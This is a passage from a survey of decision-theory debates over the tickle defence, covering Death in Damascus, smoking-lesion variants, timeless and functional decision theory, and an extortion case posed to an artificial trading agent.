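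His claim therefore applies only to agents who, as he puts it, act with integrity, meaning that their choices depend only on their probabilities, their utilities and a decision rule they accept as correct. A smoker whose lesion weakens her resolve after she has decided does not meet this condition, so the model does not improve on her position in the example from the 1983 dispute. The model may help a smoker who merely cannot detect her craving at first, provided that deliberating reveals it.

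Lewis had complained that partly rational people need a decision theory too. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is demanding as well, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's point that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs, so they may know their own minds without being able to describe them.

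These points about idealisation are fair, but they do not help Lewis's agent decide what to do. Huttegger acknowledges that CDT gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem even when deliberation leaves the act correlated with the million. His reservation is that a follower of CDT in that position still believes that hidden factors influence her choice, and so "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

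### Choices that undermine themselves

Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, a problem in which neither act is dominant and each looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. Death tells a woman that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he expects to find her, and his predictions of this kind are reliable. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, though the trip itself would leave her slightly worse off.

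| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

On EDT without deliberation, she should stay, because Death will probably find her anyway and staying saves the fare. CDT's advice is unstable, because the more confident she is of staying, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. On a version of CDT that includes deliberation and allows her to choose at random, she should flee with a probability a little below one half. Khan gives 0.474, but if Death is right 99 times in 100, the two acts tie at a probability closer to 0.449 with these payoffs. The difference does not affect the argument.

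Write s for the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f for the same probability given that she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9 − 10f

The scores are equal when s + f = 0.9. She leans towards staying above that total and towards fleeing below it. Khan calls the set of points where the scores are equal the plane of indifference.

If Death is right 99 times in 100, s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99. The independence dynamics requires them to converge but doesn't specify the value they converge to. Khan thinks it most plausible that they meet halfway, since both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust. Their total then stays at 1, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If she had thought Death a little worse at catching people who flee, so that f started at 0.85, the total would have been 0.86 and she would have become certain that she would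 flee.

Other paths from the same starting point give other answers. If s rises to meet f at 0.99, staying scores 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. If f falls to meet s at 0.01, staying scores 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. Unless she starts at the mixed choice that CDT recommends, she reaches it only if the probabilities avoid the halfway path and arrive at exactly the right point at exactly the right time. Khan calls this kind of reconciliation forced.

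Newcomb's problem avoids the difficulty because taking one box and taking both score equally only when the million is 0.1 percentage points more likely given taking one box than given taking both. Once the two conditional probabilities are equal, taking both boxes scores higher, whatever their shared value. Khan shows that this holds for a class of problems with the same structure, including the smoking case.

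Khan's test is whether the acts can still tie once the agent no longer treats her choice as evidence. With two acts and two states, they tie at some probability unless one act is dominant, in which case that act wins at every probability. Khan's result therefore extends Sobel's point about dominance to Huttegger's more careful model of deliberation.

In the popcorn problem, the cinemagoer's probability that there is popcorn starts at 0.99 given that she goes and close to zero given that she stays. If these two probabilities converge halfway, at about 0.5, going scores about −0.1 and staying about −1, so she goes. If they converge instead at 0.01, her original probability that there is popcorn, going scores −9.8 and staying about 0, so she stays. She has reason to let them converge at 0.01 if she examines her desires and finds no sudden urge for popcorn, but the independence dynamics do not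 require this.

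## Self-knowledge, decision rules and artificial agents, 2010 to 2026

How much self-knowledge the tickle defence requires depends on what the hidden condition affects. In the causal model in Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), two variables determine what an agent does, her model of her situation (M) and the decision theory she follows (D). If M includes her desires as well as her beliefs, a lesion can influence her choice only by changing her beliefs, her desires or her decision rule. The lesion might also act after she has chosen, so that she fails to carry out her decision.

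### Desires the agent can detect

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed defends EDT partly by arguing that realistic medical cases are not Newcomb problems. He keeps Eells's two main premises, that the lesion works only through the agent's beliefs and desires and that she knows what they are. Bodily states often change what people want. Smoking, for example, seems to strengthen the desire to smoke by acting on the brain's reward pathway. A lesion that people could seriously believe in would presumably work similarly, and its carriers would notice the craving.

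In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz argued that both premises of this argument were open to question. Van Fraassen's variant challenges the first. In its smoking form, the gene affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do so. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed's reply that the agent's real options are then something like either trying to smoke or not smoking. Trying to smoke is not a sign of the gene, even if smoking may be, so by EDT she should try.

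The same answer deals with the asymmetric slips that Armendt used against Eells and Sober, because those slips made people's acts, but not their choices, a sign of the lesion. But a defender of EDT now has to say what counts as an option, and the obvious answer, whatever the agent directly controls, sounds causal.

The premise about self-knowledge worries Schwarz more. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, had suggested that an agent without full information about her own probabilities and utilities could not apply a decision rule. Schwarz replies that she can meet the rule's standard without knowing either. Elsewhere in the book, Ahmed treats beliefs and desires as a kind of summary of an agent's preferences, derived from them using a theorem by Ethan Bolker. The theorem's axioms do not require the agent to know what the summary contains.

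Ahmed also suggested that an agent who starts out ignorant of her desire to smoke would learn of it by deliberating. Schwarz thinks she would learn of it too late. Once she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but she has already made up her mind, and V(abstain) is undefined because abstaining has probability zero. If she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Huttegger's model avoids this dilemma by assuming that smoking can gradually stop being bad news while she is still undecided.

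### The reductio and Smoking Lesion 2

Ahmed had another argument, meant for agents with less self-knowledge. As Schwarz reconstructs it, suppose that EDT really does recommend abstaining, and that the agent knows two things:

1. Smoking is worse news than abstaining.
2. If she abstains, it will be for that reason.

If she decides to abstain, she learns only that she did so because smoking was bad news. She may be able to infer something about her decision rule from this, but nothing about her genes. Abstaining therefore does not change her probability of having the gene. Smoking cannot change it either, because her overall probability is an average of the two conditional ones. So smoking is not bad news, which contradicts the first assumption.

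Schwarz was not sure he followed this reasoning, so he tried to construct a case it would not fit, in which people with the gene smoke because smoking is rational for them, even by the standards of EDT. In Smoking Lesion 2, the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know that.

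Suppose the invented population from the first example has the same number of carriers and the same cancer rates (50 and 1 per cent), but carriers now value smoking at +200 and everyone else values it at +10. Cancer still counts −100. If they all follow EDT and none of them knows her own type, the carriers smoke and the others abstain. Smoking is therefore a sure sign of the gene for the agent. It scores −40 and abstaining scores −1, so she should abstain according to EDT. CDT favours smoking by the usual 10.

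The reductio fails here because the agent is unsure of her own values, the first of the two things she would need to know. Smoking is bad news by those values. Only non-carriers abstain because smoking is worse news, so learning that she had abstained for that reason would tell her something about her genes.

Schwarz thought the case looked coherent but was not fully convinced. The agent's ignorance of whether she has the desire is harder to believe, because a desire that outweighs cancer ought to be easy to notice, and so ought its absence. Schwarz replied that many popular psychological theories allow for powerful unknown desires, and that a coherent case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice is enough to count against it, however unusual the case is. If he is right, Ahmed's appeal to realism defends EDT in practice but not as a general theory of rational choice.

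### A lesion that changes the decision rule

Eells and Ahmed both considered a lesion that influences which decision theory people follow, and both dismissed it. Eells's agent believes that a common cause cannot affect a rational person's choice of rule. Ahmed called the idea absurd because a realistic lesion would also make people smoke who had never heard that smoking was a sign of anything. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to those people, so the lesion must make them smoke in some way other than by changing which theory they follow.

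Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that such uninformed people need not exist. In Neal's story, everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated although smoking did not cause cancer. Everyone wanted to smoke, but wanted far more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some abstained. Researchers later discovered that smokers did get more cancer, and a randomised trial showed that smoking was not the cause. Interviewers found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The only explanation left is that something that causes cancer also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that favours smoking.

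Neal grants that this is implausible, though not much more so than the usual lesion. According to Neal, Eells's objection depends on everyone having worked out the right decision theory without error, but decades of argument about Newcomb's problem suggest that they haven't. Ahmed's objection is in tension with his own treatment of the prisoner's dilemma, where he allows that two prisoners might share a mechanism of deliberation. A prisoner who knew all her beliefs, desires and passing inclinations would still not know which choice they led to until she decided, so her choice would remain evidence about the other prisoner's.

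In an invented example where the lesion works through the decision rule, 90 per cent of the 200 carriers follow a rule that favours smoking, as do 10 per cent of the other 800 people. All 1,000 people value smoking at +10. Carriers therefore make up 180 of the 260 smokers and 20 of the 740 abstainers. For an agent who doesn't know which rule she follows, smoking scores −24.9 and abstaining −2.3.

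Neal argues that she should smoke anyway. Suppose that she can pay a small fee to find out whether she has the lesion, that taking the test is no evidence that she has it, and that she gains nothing from the knowledge itself. Whatever the result, smoking will then score 10 more than abstaining, so she will smoke. Before the test, this plan scores −0.8, less the fee. EDT therefore favours paying up to about 1.5 for a result that cannot change what she does next, even though she could smoke at once without paying. Neal finds this clearly irrational. Ahmed had already answered a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by saying that the agent faces different decisions before and after she gets the information. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't make paying the fee look more sensible.

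A defender of EDT could also treat the rule as a tickle. An agent who knows that she follows EDT seems to belong with the 740 abstainers, so her chance of having the lesion is 0.027 whether or not she smokes. Under EDT she should then smoke. But if followers of EDT reason this way, they stop abstaining, and the correlation in the example disappears. Neal's case therefore works only if the people in it cannot tell, before deciding, which rule they follow, and Neal does allow for rules that people use unconsciously.

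### Newcomb's problem without a telling tickle

Neal builds the same kind of ignorance into the definition of Newcomb's problem. Let C be the event that the predictor is right, r the predictor's accuracy, and B everything the participant knows while deliberating, including private facts such as a first inclination to take one box. Neal requires that

P(C | one box & B) = P(C | both boxes & B) = r

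An informative tickle breaks this condition. If r is 0.9, but a tickle makes the participant 95 per cent sure that the million is there whichever choice she makes, the probability that the predictor was right is 0.95 if she takes one box and 0.05 if she takes both. She is then no longer in a Newcomb problem by Neal's definition. Neal also stipulates that participants care only about the money and have the same beliefs about the set-up, so those who choose differently must be following different rules or applying a rule more or less well.

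Ahmed had similarly said that someone who can sense the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion case. If so, the tickle defence shows only that a self-aware agent is not in such a case, rather than that EDT handles such cases correctly.

Neal describes a predictor who might exist, since defining these conditions does not show that anyone ever meets them. The predictor sorts people into categories and uses statistics on how often people in each category take one box. EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, but Neal holds that participants should take both. Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to the condition. A participant who thinks of a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that statistics about people like her reflect it. The predictor can reduce that risk by keeping the categories secret, but whether the risk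 would be low enough in practice is an empirical question.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

Eells wanted EDT to agree with CDT in both the medical cases and Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, objected to the agreement in Newcomb's problem. He wanted a decision procedure that ignores the lesion in the medical cases but still takes one box.

His medical example uses chewing gum rather than smoking because readers know that smoking causes cancer. A gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Yet overall, 90 per cent of chewers die, compared with only 10 per cent of non-chewers. (These overall rates cannot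 be exact averages of the rates for the two groups, but the intended pattern is clear.) Once an agent has noticed her desire to chew gum, chewing gives her no further evidence that she has the gene, only evidence that she is less likely to die of an abscess.

Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning for an agent who can introspect. He is less satisfied with Eells's feedback loop for agents who cannot easily discover their own motives, because the loop is not guaranteed to end. He also rejects applying the defence to the chewing-gum problem but not to Newcomb's problem, unless someone can justify the difference.

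He proposes that the two cases differ in whether a follower of CDT would commit herself in advance. If she could bind herself to one box before the predictor's forecast, she would, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because doing so would not change her genes. Timeless decision theory builds on this difference by treating a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which a predictor's model of the agent may also carry out but a gene does not.

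Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed a successor theory, FDT, and fully modelled the smoking lesion. Carriers of the lesion have a 99 per cent chance of fatal cancer and others 1 per cent, and survival is worth $1,000,000. The lesion determines which of two utility functions an agent has, one valuing smoking at $1,000 and the other at −$1, and she cannot tell which is hers. She uses FDT in both cases, so the lesion, unlike the one in Neal's story, changes only an input to her decision procedure.

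An agent with the taste for smoking asks what would follow if the procedure, run with that taste, produced the answer "smoke". Her probability p of having the lesion stays the same, and smoking is better by p × $1,000. The $1,000 is multiplied by p because she doesn't know whether she is a carrier, and a non-carrier's act depends on the procedure run with the other utility function.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless called the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advised philosophers to abandon it. They agreed with Eells that uncertainty about one's own desires is contrived. They also pointed out that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so the correlation that is supposed to worry them could not exist. The first complaint also applies to Smoking Lesion 2, but the second does not. Its carriers want to smoke so badly that under EDT they should, whereas $1,000 is far too little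 to outweigh the bad news.

### Agents that cannot predict their own acts

The premise about self-knowledge seems easier to satisfy for an artificial agent. Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, argued that an AI system would know its own utility function, and so would know whether it valued the counterpart of smoking. Fallenstein concluded that the system would behave correctly in the smoking lesion case if it took that fact into account. The argument assumes that the system can inspect its utility function.

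Fallenstein therefore looked for a better objection to EDT and devised one with Nate Soares. A trading agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest and very good at predicting such agents finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends an e-mail asking for $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The e-mail explains all this. Given the e-mail, paying means a loss of $100 million and refusing means a loss of $150 million, so under EDT the agent should pay.

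This policy is expensive because an agent disposed to pay gets the e-mail whenever there is no scandal, and loses $99.6 million on average in payments that prevent nothing. One disposed to refuse gets the e-mail only when it was going to lose the $150 million anyway.

In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski tried out a tickle defence for the agent. If the agent can work out that it is the kind that pays, it can also work out that the researcher expected payment. Refusing would then not be a sign of a scandal, so the agent should refuse. This self-knowledge could help only if the researcher is sometimes wrong. Casper (2020) explains in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that a perfect correlation between act and outcome defeats the tickle defence.

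Demski found the defence implausible and pointed to an agent design for which it fails. Under what he called the chicken rule, an agent that can prove which act it will perform does something else. Otherwise it performs the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act. As long as its proofs are sound, the agent never proves in advance what it will do, so it may have a complete description of its own program and still not know whether it will pay. It does know that the researcher predicts well, so paying remains good news, and it pays.

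A designer might want such a rule because an EDT agent that is certain of its act cannot evaluate the alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent choosing between $1 and $100. If it is certain that it will take the $1, the expected utility of taking the $100 is undefined, and it takes the $1. The chicken rule keeps the agent uncertain of its act so that it can evaluate both options, but that uncertainty also leaves its act as evidence of what the researcher predicted.

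The chicken rule does not cause this problem in the smoking case, because the hidden condition there affects the agent's desires, which an agent can know without knowing what it will do. In the original population, the craving screened smoking off from the lesion without determining whether a person smoked. An artificial agent that could read its own utility function would be in the same position, even if the rule prevented it from predicting its choice. The researcher's e-mail, however, depends on what the agent's program will output, and reading the utility function does not reveal that.
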